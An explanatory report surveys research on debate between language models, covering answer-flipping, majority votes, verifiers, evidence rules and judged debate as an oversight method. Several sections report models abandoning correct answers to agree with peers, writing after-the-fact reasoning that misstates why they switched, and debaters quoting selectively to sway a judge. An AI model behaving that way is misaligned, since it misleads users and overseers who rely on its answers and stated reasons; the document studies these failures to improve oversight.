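# Requiring evidence and verification in debates between language models

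## How do language models debate, and how does debate go wrong?

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise or defend their own before the group settles on a result. Researchers proposed it in 2023 as a way to get more accurate answers from models without retraining them. It often works, but a model that reads its peers' answers may also abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and much later research has looked for ways to prevent this.

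One proposed remedy is an evidence requirement, which counts a critique only if it points to something checkable, such as a quotation, a faulty step or a failing test. Another is an acceptance gate, which lets an answer through only if it passes a stated check. A verifier, which is another model or an ordinary program, usually examines the answer and returns a verdict.

### The standard procedure

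In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) described the four-step version of debate that many later studies copy.

1. Several copies of one model, the debaters, answer the question separately and write out their reasoning.
2. Each debater receives the responses of all the others, with a prompt that asks it to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
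3. The debaters repeat the exchange for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The answer that most debaters hold at the end becomes the group's answer.

Let gᵢ(t) be debater i's response after round t. The opening response gᵢ(0) depends only on the question q. Each later response gᵢ(t) depends on q, the debater's own previous response gᵢ(t−1), and the previous response gⱼ(t−1) of every other debater j. So after the opening round, the only new input is text the other debaters wrote, and no step brings in outside facts or checks an answer against anything.

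In one of Du and colleagues' examples, debate leads a model to correct its wrong answer. The problem asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One debater correctly calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The other set up the algebra wrong and got 225. After reading the first debater's working, it changed its answer to 560, correcting the number of rubies but getting the emeralds wrong. A round later, it reached 595.

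Du and colleagues had three copies of the ChatGPT model of the time debate for two rounds, which raised accuracy on short arithmetic expressions from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8%. Three copies that voted without discussion reached 69.0%. The advantage was smaller on grade-school word problems, where debate reached 85.0% and voting 81.0%, each with an uncertainty of nearly four points. In some debates, every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which is impossible when copies only vote.

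In the same experiments, the debaters were rather "agreeable", as the paper puts it, perhaps because developers train such models on human feedback. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

The basic design has changed little since. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that the field had converged on a narrow pattern in which debaters read everything the others write in full and a vote decides the outcome. In their view, researchers adopted this pattern by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

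### Peer debate and judged debate

Motger and colleagues also found no accepted definition of debate. Some papers expect the debaters to reach a common answer, some do not, and some leave the result to a judge. Whether there is a judge matters most, because it changes who can be misled.

In peer debate, the kind described above, the participants all look for the right answer, and the group's output is the answer most of them believe at the end. In judged debate, participants present arguments to a judge, either a model or a person, who reads the exchange and decides the outcome. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish the two in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and trace judged debate to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues. Judged debate is meant for oversight, since a judge that could not solve a problem unaided may still be able to tell which side's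 argument is sound. In the form that Elasky and colleagues study, a proposer writes an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules the answer correct or incorrect. Peer debate fails when debaters give up right answers, but judged debate can fail even when no debater changes position, if the judge believes the wrong one.

The two kinds of debate need different baselines. The natural baseline for peer debate is a majority vote, in which the same models answer separately and the most common answer wins. This is the same as stopping the debate after its first step, so a debate that can't beat the vote has gained nothing from the discussion. According to a 2025 analysis by Choi, Zhu and Li, the opening vote accounts for much of what researchers had credited to debate.

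Judged debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer to the judge and no critic replies. If the judge does better with debate, the improvement comes from the critic. Some older experiments required the consultant to defend an assigned position, even one it would not have endorsed, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy, in which the model defends its own answer.

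### Harmful flips

A harmful flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one during the debate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, looked for such flips in groups of three debaters drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three small models of clearly different ability. They tested ten group compositions on common-sense questions, a broad exam called MMLU, and grade-school mathematics. For each group, they compared a majority vote on the opening answers with one taken after two rounds of debate.

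Debate lowered accuracy on the common-sense questions in all ten groups. On MMLU, it lowered accuracy in seven groups, with the largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral models. In mathematics, it raised accuracy in six groups and lowered it in four. Many of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each sample had only 100 questions, even with five repetitions. The large losses are less likely to be due to chance, and they occurred mainly in groups with weak members. A group in which most members were strong, with two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral model, also lost about two percentage points on both the common-sense questions and MMLU.

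More debaters switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. Switching to a wrong answer was most likely when no other debater shared the right answer, and became less likely as more peers agreed with it.

Wynn and colleagues then tried to reduce harmful flips by telling each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. They based this on a finding from political science that survey respondents answer factual questions with less partisan bias when they are paid for correct answers. The prompt gave the models no new way to recognise a correct answer. Harmful flips did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

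Models also change their answers when merely asked to think again, so a count of flips does not show that peers caused them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five copies of GPT-4o on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three conditions: with no peer answers, with the peers' answers only, and with the peers' answers and reasoning. With no peer answers, the copies still changed their answers 37% of the time.

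The cases where a copy kept its answer in that control give a cleaner measure of peer influence. In 960 of these 3,277 cases, the debater switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. It went from right to wrong in 295 cases, from wrong to right in 349, and from one wrong answer to another in 316. Corrections slightly outnumbered new errors, the opposite of what Wynn and colleagues found. The two studies used different models in different mixtures, and the direction of a switch depends heavily on the peers' answers. About half of the debaters that were wrong and kept their answer when alone had no correct peer to learn from. Gains and losses also cancelled out in the majority vote, where full debate and solitary reconsideration both reached 77.35% accuracy over all 4,900 questions. Debate used 57% more tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

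Debate can make models agree on wrong answers more often, even when it barely changes accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with the same number of rounds of solitary reflection in three open models. Debate was slightly more accurate than the opening majority vote, but it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reflection did. A user who treats three agreeing models as three independent opinions will therefore be misled more often after debate.

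The same researchers took debaters that were about to change their answers and made them answer right after reading their peers, before writing any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the eventual new answers were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3% for changes under reflection. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B. The reasoning such a debater then writes is therefore poor evidence of why it changed its answer. Peers' reasoning still influenced debaters more than a bare answer did.

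Models can also abandon right answers even without being given an argument. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open models of modest size on questions they had already answered correctly. They inserted six lines stating the same wrong answer, with no argument and no named speaker, and asked again. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were simply asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the figure to 79.4%. This was a deliberate stress test that used the wrong answer each model already found most plausible, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary debates. But a debater does see the same wrong answer twice when two peers make the same mistake.

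### Facing a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles to study the effect of majorities. In each puzzle, some characters are knights, who always tell the truth, some are knaves, who always lie, and some are spies, who may do either. The solver must work out each character's role from what the characters say. The debaters discussed one character at a time, and each then reconsidered its own answer for that character. Every puzzle has a known solution, so the researchers could score each step.

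Debate helped a great deal here. The share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17.33% to 69.33% with four characters and from 3.33% to 36.00% with eight. A stronger model broke ties at the end, which may account for part of the group's gain, but the individual debaters also improved, from 35.33% to 77.11% on the smallest puzzles. On these tasks, a debater with a sound argument can show exactly where another's argument goes wrong, which probably explains much of the contrast with common-sense questions.

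Yet the debaters rarely escaped a shared mistake. When a debater began a round in a correct majority, it ended the round correct more than 97% of the time. When it began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of the teams, in 3.6%. Because these debaters started out wrong, the figures measure how often a model breaks away from a shared error, not how often a lone correct debater gives up its answer. Corrections against a wrong majority were rare, but of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, they were the most strongly associated with final accuracy.

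*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports how often debaters abandon correct verdicts in a different task, where small models decide whether a student's solution to a problem is correct, with the reference answer supplied. In the debate version, three models gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another and refined their verdicts for up to five rounds, stopping as soon as all three agreed. In one setup, with three copies of Qwen3-4B, wrong peers swayed the right debater in 35–40% of the cases that began in disagreement. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.81% for a single copy to 87.04% after debate, partly because debates that began in agreement ended at once. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of correct or incorrect gives the debaters little to examine, so the critiques can convey confidence without substance.

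All of these debaters are small or dated models, and susceptibility varies widely between models. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports on debates among three copies of the same model. Correct majorities became incorrect in roughly 0–2% of cases for the DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic families, and in 8–25% for Meta, Phi and Qwen. Some of these reversals occurred even in models that reason at length before answering.

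### Where the two rules act

Suppose three models must work out 17 + 6 × 4 − 9. Two of them work from left to right and get 83 (17 + 6 = 23, 23 × 4 = 92, 92 − 9 = 83). The third multiplies first and correctly gets 32. In the next round, it receives the other two answers and changes its own to 83, with an apology for getting the order of its steps wrong. All three models now give the same wrong answer. A majority vote at the start would also have returned 83, so the change did not affect the result, but it removed the group's only correct answer and the chance that the other two models would switch to it.

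Under an evidence requirement, the two models that got 83 could not use their agreement as a critique of the third model's answer, 32, because agreement is not evidence of a mistake in its working. They would have to name a faulty step, and every step is correct (6 × 4 = 24, 17 + 24 = 41, 41 − 9 = 32). The third model can point out that the others added 17 + 6 first, which breaks the order of operations. Since a model can also call a sound step faulty, the rule only works if someone checks the evidence.

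An acceptance gate could use a calculator to evaluate the expression at the end of the debate and reject 83. By then no debater holds 32, so the system would have to reopen the debate or return no answer. The gate could also check the third model's change from 32 to 83 when it happens, before all the debaters have abandoned the right answer.

### Measuring a gate or a judge

A calculator settles the example, but most questions have no equivalent, and a verifier that is itself a language model makes mistakes of its own. It can let a wrong answer through, a false acceptance, or turn a right answer away, a false rejection. Suppose a gate examines 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

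| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Rejected | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The gate makes 16 false acceptances (40% of the wrong answers) and 6 false rejections (10% of the right ones). Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 54 of 70, or 77%. Its recall, the share of right answers that it accepts, is 54 of 60, or 90%. A stricter gate usually has higher precision and lower recall. When the three best judges in *SLMJury* had to give a one-word verdict, about 60–65% of their errors were false acceptances.

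Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 78% in the table. It can flatter a lazy judge. If 90 of the 100 answers were right, a judge that accepted everything would score 90% without detecting a single error. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

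The F1 for the right answers in the table is 0.83. For the wrong answers, F1 measures how well the gate rejects them. Of the 30 answers it rejects, 24 are wrong, and it catches 24 of the 40 wrong answers, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.76. The judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0 on wrong answers, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47 despite its 90% accuracy.

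## Why would evidence do better than a vote?

A majority vote counts supporters, so a wrong answer with three supporters beats a right answer with two. Discussion does not reliably fix this problem if the debaters judge an answer only by how many peers hold it. Evidence can fix the problem only if it favours the right answer more strongly than the debaters already do.

### Debate without a signal for the truth

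Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged when debaters mix opinions without any signal that favours the truth. The proof uses a simplified debater that works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The debater answers by drawing a ball at random. It then reads the whole group's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. The more often an answer appears, the more likely the debater is to give it next time.

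Suppose five identical debaters each start with two balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so each has a 40% chance of being right. Each debater then adds one ball for every answer given. On average, two of the five answers are right, so each debater ends up with four balls out of ten for the right answer, which is still 40%. In a single debate, four answers may be right, which raises the share to six in ten, or none may be, which lowers it to two in ten. Averaged over all possible debates, these gains and losses cancel exactly.

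Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may grow or vanish but has an expected value after the next bet equal to its value now. If p(t) is a debater's probability of giving the right answer after round t, then

E[p(t) | the debate up to round t−1] = p(t−1)

The equation holds whenever a debater's own probability equals the average among the debaters it reads. Identical debaters who all read one another meet this condition. In a mixed group, individual debaters may not meet it, although the group's pooled probability can still be a martingale. The most important assumption here is that a debater adds one ball per answer whether the answer is right or wrong. The urn model has no step in which a debater reads an argument and finds the mistake in it.

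Voting raises accuracy under the same assumptions. If five independent debaters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time, and adding more voters raises that figure. Debate leaves each debater's expected accuracy at 60% but makes their answers more alike, so a later vote combines less independent opinion.

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five debaters on seven benchmarks. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the opening answers scored 76.9% on average, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single copy of the model. The order was the same with Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison depends on how a program extracts the final answer from each response. On grade-school mathematics, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7% when the debaters had to use a fixed answer format, but debate won by 75.3% to 67.0% under an older extraction method.

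The debaters' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round on most benchmarks, as the theory predicts. But on formal logic, the average for Qwen2.5-7B debaters fell from 49.4% after the first round to 40.5% after the fifth. The theory does not predict a steady decline, so debate can lower accuracy in practice.

Choi and colleagues also tested how much a perfect signal would help. They used the answer key to lock in a debater's answer as soon as it was right, while wrong answers could still change. After five rounds, average accuracy reached 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. They then replaced the answer key with the majority's answer. Debaters that kept any answer matching the previous majority averaged 75.2%, and debaters that adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time averaged 75.8%. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but neither reached the 76.9% accuracy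 of a vote on the opening answers. The vote adds no information about the truth beyond what those answers contain.

Weaker signals would also work, according to later theory. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), weighting each answer by the debater's stated confidence makes expected accuracy rise during the debate if debaters tend to state higher confidence in right answers. More varied opening answers raise the chance of success at the start but don't change what debate does afterwards.

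Different assumptions about debaters lead to different theorems. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 proof that debate can beat the opening vote when debaters infer a shared hidden concept from one another's responses. Estornell and Liu started from a similar assumption in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), but proved that as a group of identical models grows, another round becomes less likely to change the leading idea, and that expected accuracy falls as more debaters share a misconception.

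### Recoverable headroom

Evidence can correct a wrong vote only if some debater has proposed the right answer. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore separate two requirements. A debater must produce the right answer, and the procedure that selects the final answer must choose it when the vote does not. They use the term "recoverable headroom" for the share of questions on which a debater proposed the right answer but the opening vote went to a wrong one.

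Whatever procedure produces the final answer, its gain over the opening vote is

gain = headroom × recovery + (share never proposed) × newly right − (share the vote had right) × damage

Recovery is the fraction of headroom questions that end up right. The newly right rate is the fraction of questions that end up right even though no model proposed the right answer at the start. Damage is the fraction of questions that the vote got right but the final answer gets wrong. The equation is true by definition for any debate, judge or gate.

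Suppose the opening vote is right on 700 of 1,000 questions. On another 120, someone proposed the right answer but lost the vote, and on the remaining 180 nobody proposed it. With a recovery rate of 50%, a newly right rate of 5% and a damage rate of 4%, the result is:

| Opening answers | Questions | Right at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote right | 700 | 672 | −28 |
| Vote wrong, right answer proposed | 120 | 60 | +60 |
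| Vote wrong, right answer never proposed | 180 | 9 | +9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 741 | +41 |

The identity gives 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.05 − 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.041, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. Because the vote is right so often, even a small damage rate loses many right answers. If damage rose from 4% to 10%, the procedure would lose 70 right answers and do slightly worse than the vote, even though it still recovered half the headroom.

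In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. After the debate, the majority was right on 74.3% of the questions, and the outvoted debater was right on another 175, or 10.0%. Zhao and colleagues measure this second share on the opening answers instead. GPT-4o, acting as judge, then read each split debate and decided whether to overturn the majority. It recovered 70 of the 175 right answers but also overturned 94 correct majorities, so accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

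He and colleagues did better with a small statistical classifier, which looked at features such as whether the minority held its position and who introduced new arguments. It overturned 39 wrong majorities and only 9 right ones, a net gain of 1.7 points. That was with a threshold tuned separately for each benchmark, and with a single threshold the gain was 1.1 points. The classifier recovered barely half as many right answers as GPT-4o but did better overall because it overturned so few right majorities.

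Zhao and colleagues report the same breakdown for their own debates. They created varied debaters by making small random changes to the weights of two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, and then picked teams of four whose members tended to solve different problems. One selection method used known answers, and the other used only how much the debaters agreed. The table shows teams they picked using competition mathematics and tested on 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam. The values from "Recovered" to "Gain" are in percentage points of the whole test.

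| Model and selection | Opening vote | Headroom | Recovered | Newly right | Damage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by agreement | 72.33% | 11.67% | 5.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | +4.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, by known answers | 75.33% | 8.33% | 4.00 | 0.33 | 3.00 | +1.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B, by agreement | 55.33% | 14.67% | 5.33 | 0.67 | 3.00 | +3.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B, by known answers | 54.00% | 15.33% | 4.00 | 0.33 | 2.00 | +2.33 |

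Nearly all the improvement came from answers that some debater had proposed before the discussion began. One percentage point is only three questions, so the differences between teams are uncertain. The Qwen team with the smallest gain had the highest final score, 76.67%, because its opening vote was already better.

Headroom alone does not guarantee a gain. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, all four kinds of OLMo team started with 3.33 to 6.33 points of headroom but finished 0.33 to 1.67 points less accurate than their opening vote. Across four benchmarks, gains tended to be larger where headroom was larger, with a correlation of 0.77 for Qwen and 0.55 for OLMo. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities subtract the same opening vote, so an unluckily low vote inflates both.

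### Evidence as extra votes

To explain how a right minority can win, Zhao and colleagues extend the urn. Each answer starts with some prior weight, which stands for the model's leaning before the debate, and gains one vote for each debater that proposes it. Evidence then adds a further weight, as if extra debaters had voted:

share of an answer = (its prior weight + its votes + its evidence weight) / (the same total over all answers)

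Without evidence weights, this is just the number of supporters plus a prior, and a right answer has no advantage over a wrong one with the same support.

Take five debaters, three with the same wrong answer and two with the right one, and a prior weight of 2 split evenly between the answers. The wrong answer has 1 + 3 = 4 and the right answer has 1 + 2 = 3, so the right answer's share is 3/7, about 43%. Now add evidence with a total weight of 2:

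| Evidence for right answer | Evidence for wrong answer | Totals, right against wrong | Right answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 against 5.2 | 42% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 against 4.8 | 47% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.6 against 4.4 | 51% |

The right answer's share rises only if it receives more than its existing share, 3/7, of the evidence weight. To win, it needs an evidence lead of more than 1, because the wrong answer starts 4 to 3 ahead. In the middle row, evidence raises the right answer's share, but the wrong answer still wins.

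The condition also shows why more argument is not enough. If all five debaters bring equally weighty evidence for their own answers, 40% of it supports the right answer. That is below 3/7 (about 43%), so the right answer loses ground. Evidence helps only when right answers have more of it per supporter than wrong answers do. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar condition for individual debaters, whose expected accuracy rises when their private critique puts more weight on the right answer than their current belief does.

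Requiring evidence can give the right answer more weight, but only if the check on the evidence works. If the check fails, a polished false argument also gains weight, and the same weighting makes the group less accurate.

Zhao and colleagues describe the extra votes as a theoretical abstraction and have not observed any such counter inside a language model. With freely chosen weights, the formula could fit almost any outcome after the fact, so it explains a debate only if someone can estimate the weights independently. A critic's main job is to find fault, but the formula has no negative weights, so a critique that refutes one answer without defending another can count only as support for the alternatives.

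### Changing the evidence while holding the answers fixed

To estimate the effect of evidence, Zhao and colleagues varied only the messages a debater received from its peers, keeping the question, the debater, its opening answer and the list of candidate answers the same. They sampled 50 saved debates for each of the four combinations of their two models and two benchmarks, MMLU-Redux and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The opening answers in each debate included at least one right and one wrong.

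One test measured how far a real peer response with the right answer moved a debater that had started with a wrong one. The measure was the log probability of the right answer minus the log probability of a particular wrong answer. Compared with a neutral message, the peer response raised this margin by 4.57 to 11.40, depending on the model and benchmark. Even an increase of 4.57 multiplies the odds of the right answer over that wrong answer by nearly 100.

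The researchers expressed these shifts as votes by finding how many short messages supporting the right answer had the same effect. The typical peer response was worth about two such messages on GPQA and more than three on MMLU-Redux. One full response can therefore have more influence than several bare endorsements, which could not be predicted by counting supporters.

A debater might still be copying the peer's answer and ignoring its reasoning. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took right and wrong rationales from the saved debates, removed every stated answer and reference to an option, and matched the rationales in length. In all four combinations, the debater favoured the right answer more after correct reasoning than after wrong reasoning. The difference in margin was 4.59 and 5.50 for Qwen, and 2.01 and 2.10 for OLMo.

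Correct reasoning also shifted the probabilities more than wrong reasoning shifted them the other way, and the extra-votes model depends on this asymmetry. This is the paper's best evidence that content matters apart from repetition. But the test measured probabilities, not the accuracy of the debaters' answers, and a rationale without its last line may still point clearly to one option.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had the debaters generate new answers after reading three short messages from peers. Average accuracy was 32.5% when the messages were neutral and 65.5% when all three supported the right answer. There was no such improvement when the messages withheld the answer, or when they gave a rationale from another question with its answer removed.

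| Model and benchmark | Neutral | Support for right answer | Answer withheld | Unrelated rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 32% | 46% | 34% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Redux | 38% | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPQA | 30% | 86% | 30% | 30% |
| OLMo-3-7B, MMLU-Redux | 30% | 88% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 32.5% | 65.5% | 31.5% | 22.5% |

The doubling is a weaker test of evidence than it looks, because the supporting messages all endorsed the right answer. A debater that just followed its peers would also have improved, and it would presumably have followed three wrong peers too. OLMo accounts for most of the rise, with gains of 56 and 58 points against 14 and 4 for Qwen. This may be more because OLMo agrees more readily than because it understands evidence better. Qwen's 4-point gain on MMLU-Redux is two questions out of 50. Qwen gained 30 points in the same comparison with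 a different debate prompt, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

### How much the discussion adds

In their full debates, Zhao and colleagues chose the final answer by a vote, with a judge to break ties. The judge might therefore have produced the gains, with the discussion adding nothing. To check, they applied the same vote and judge to the saved answers from every round and averaged the results over four kinds of team and five benchmarks.

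| Round | Vote alone | Vote with judge | Someone has the right answer | Headroom | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opening answers) | 76.09% | 76.45% | 83.99% | 7.90% | 66.49% |
| 1 | 78.09% | 77.99% | 85.32% | 7.23% | 72.13% |
| 2 | 78.32% | 78.34% | 82.20% | 3.88% | 86.14% |
| 3 | 78.35% | 78.52% | 80.56% | 2.21% | 91.71% |
| 5 | 78.20% | 78.22% | 79.26% | 1.06% | 95.81% |

An immediate ruling by the judge was only 0.36 points more accurate than the opening vote. Accuracy with the judge then rose from 76.45% to 78.52% by round 3, so the immediate ruling cannot explain the improvement. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and discussion after round 3 did not raise accuracy.

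The control has no condition in which the debaters revised their answers alone, so it does not show that they needed to see each other's answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a model that revised alone did as well as or better than debate on hard MMLU questions, for all three models tested. In the GPT-4o experiment, reconsidering alone also did as well as debate. Some of the 2.07 points may therefore come from a second attempt at the problem.

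Meanwhile, the headroom shrank from 7.90% to 1.06%. Some minorities with the right answer had won over their group, but others had abandoned that answer. The teams ended with the right answer on only 41% to 53% of the questions that had headroom at the start, depending on how the researchers chose the team.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how this loss of disagreement changes the effect of outside evidence. Seven models judged whether pieces of code were correct, and Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running some of the code's tests. One replaced vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three. Before the debate, the replacement changed the panel's verdict in 8 of 2,037 trials, each time for the better. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2% but barely changed accuracy. With so few panels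 still divided, the replacement no longer changed any verdicts.

Asking the models to look again without showing them their peers' responses produced about 80% of that rise in unanimity. In this setting, evidence that counts as one vote has to arrive before the models look again. This limit does not apply to a gate that can overrule the whole panel.

The practical gains in *When Debate Helps* are small. Over five runs, teams picked to cover different problems beat ordinary debate by 1.14 and 1.46 points with Qwen, and by 0.96 and 2.01 points with OLMo, depending on the selection method. The reported intervals cover random variation between runs but not the choice of test questions, and two of the four come close to zero. The gains also come from a better choice of debaters, since the comparison doesn't change the rules about evidence.

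The closest thing to such a rule was the prompt's wording. The main version told debaters to verify their answer against their peers' answers and to note the most important point of agreement or disagreement. A plainer version told them to compare solutions and revise if needed. Across 15 combinations of benchmark and team, final accuracy was 78.17% with the request to verify and 78.10% without it. Debaters had to write a note about what they had verified, but no one checked it, and a poor note had no consequences.

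## What evidence can a critic be made to give?

No one checked the debaters' notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but other systems do check critiques. Some compare a quotation with its source, or score an explanation against the documents it is based on. Others only prescribe the form of a critique and leave another model to judge its content.

### Four ways a piece of evidence can fail

Evidence raises four separate questions, and a check that answers one of them can leave the others open.

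- Existence: does the source contain the quoted text?
- Relevance: does the text bear on the point in dispute?
- Support: if the text is true, does it make the conclusion more likely?
- Truth: is what the source states true?

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a real mistake that shows why the distinction matters. HerO, an earlier fact-checking system built on a single model, checked the claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. It rejected the claim because one document put the urban share at 36% in 2008, even though it had also retrieved a more recent document that gave 52%.

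Suppose a critic quotes the older document against the claim. The quotation is accurate, it concerns the right country and statistic, and the figure may well have been correct for 2008. But a 2008 figure does not show what the share is now, so an accurate quotation has led to a false conclusion.

Now suppose the critic finds an old web page that says, without giving a date, that 36% of Nigerians live in urban areas. This figure contradicts the claim, but it is no longer true.

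| | "36% in 2008" | "36%", undated |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance | Yes | Yes |
| Support for rejecting the claim | No | Yes |
| Truth | Yes | No |

A program that only looks for the quoted words would pass both quotations. A model that compares the quotation with the conclusion could catch the first, but would need another source to catch the second. It would also need another source to catch a false statement that someone had planted in a document.

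### Quotations that a program can match

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a long story. Both could read the story but the judge could not, so the judge depended on what the debaters chose to quote. A program checked whether each quotation existed in the story and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly, and as unverified otherwise.

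Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after reading these debates, compared with 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Because the baseline had no debate, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the quotation check.

An exact match stops a debater from inventing text, but the debater can still quote selectively. How much this matters depends on how easily the wrong side can find something to quote. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model an ideal judge that must choose between yes and no after a message from debater A and another from debater B:

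log-odds of yes after the debate = log-odds before + log [P(A's message | yes) / P(A's message | no)] + log [P(B's message | yes) / P(B's message | no)]

A message shifts this judge's belief only if it is more likely under one answer than under the other. Suppose debater A argues for yes and can find a genuine, helpful-looking quotation 90% of the time when yes is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. One such quotation multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which takes an undecided judge from 50% to 60%. If debater B is equally good at finding quotations for no and also produces one, the odds fall by the same factor and the judge is back at 50%, even though both quotations are verified. The judge can then make progress only by weighing their content.

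Chen and colleagues also tested a quotation check in a protocol called ColMAD. The task was to decide whether a GPT-4 response contained an error. There were three sets of 140 responses. In one set GPT-4 had written maths problems to a specification, in another it had checked claims against supplied text, and in the third it had judged whether a question was answerable. Two models first gave separate verdicts. If they agreed, the system returned that verdict without a debate. Otherwise, they debated using quotations from the task, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified before the judge read it.

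The paper's main score is F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight. Precision and recall here measure how well the judge flags faulty responses:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Removing the quotation check barely changed the average when Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini were the debaters and Llama was also the judge. The researchers then removed two more requirements, a stated confidence level and a self-audit in which the debater names one way its argument might fail.

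| Version | Claims checked against text | Answerability | Average of all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 88.98 | 79.74 | 86.20 |
| No quotation check | 88.30 | 80.47 | 86.15 |
| No stated confidence either | 86.72 | 82.09 | 86.01 |
| No self-audit either | 84.05 | 82.80 | 85.58 |

Across ten repeats of the full protocol with random sampling, the average had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a difference of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from random variation. One likely reason for the small effect is that this judge, unlike the one in Khan and colleagues' design, could read the source and so could look up a quotation without the program's help.

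In the two columns for separate sets, the three requirements together raised the score by nearly five points where GPT-4 had checked claims against a supplied text, and lowered it by about three on answerability. Errors in the answerability set come mostly from wrong background knowledge, and a task of about 120 tokens contains little that a critic could quote against them. These are single runs on 140 responses, but the pattern suggests that a quotation rule suits questions whose answer is in the text.

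A higher F2 can mean that a critic is better at detecting errors or just that it flags more responses, because about 62% of the responses contain an error. A judge that flagged every response would have perfect recall and 62% precision, which gives an average F2 of 89.2. That is higher than the score of any model or debate protocol in the comparison, but lower than the human annotators' 91.98. The same judge would have an F1 of 76.8, compared with 76.12 for the full protocol with this pair.

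### Documents that the debaters find for themselves

Quotations can be checked only against a fixed source, and in fact-checking the debaters have to find one first. In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave two debaters different search tools. One searched an index of Wikipedia articles and the other the live web, and each search returned three documents. The debaters then labelled a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and explained why.

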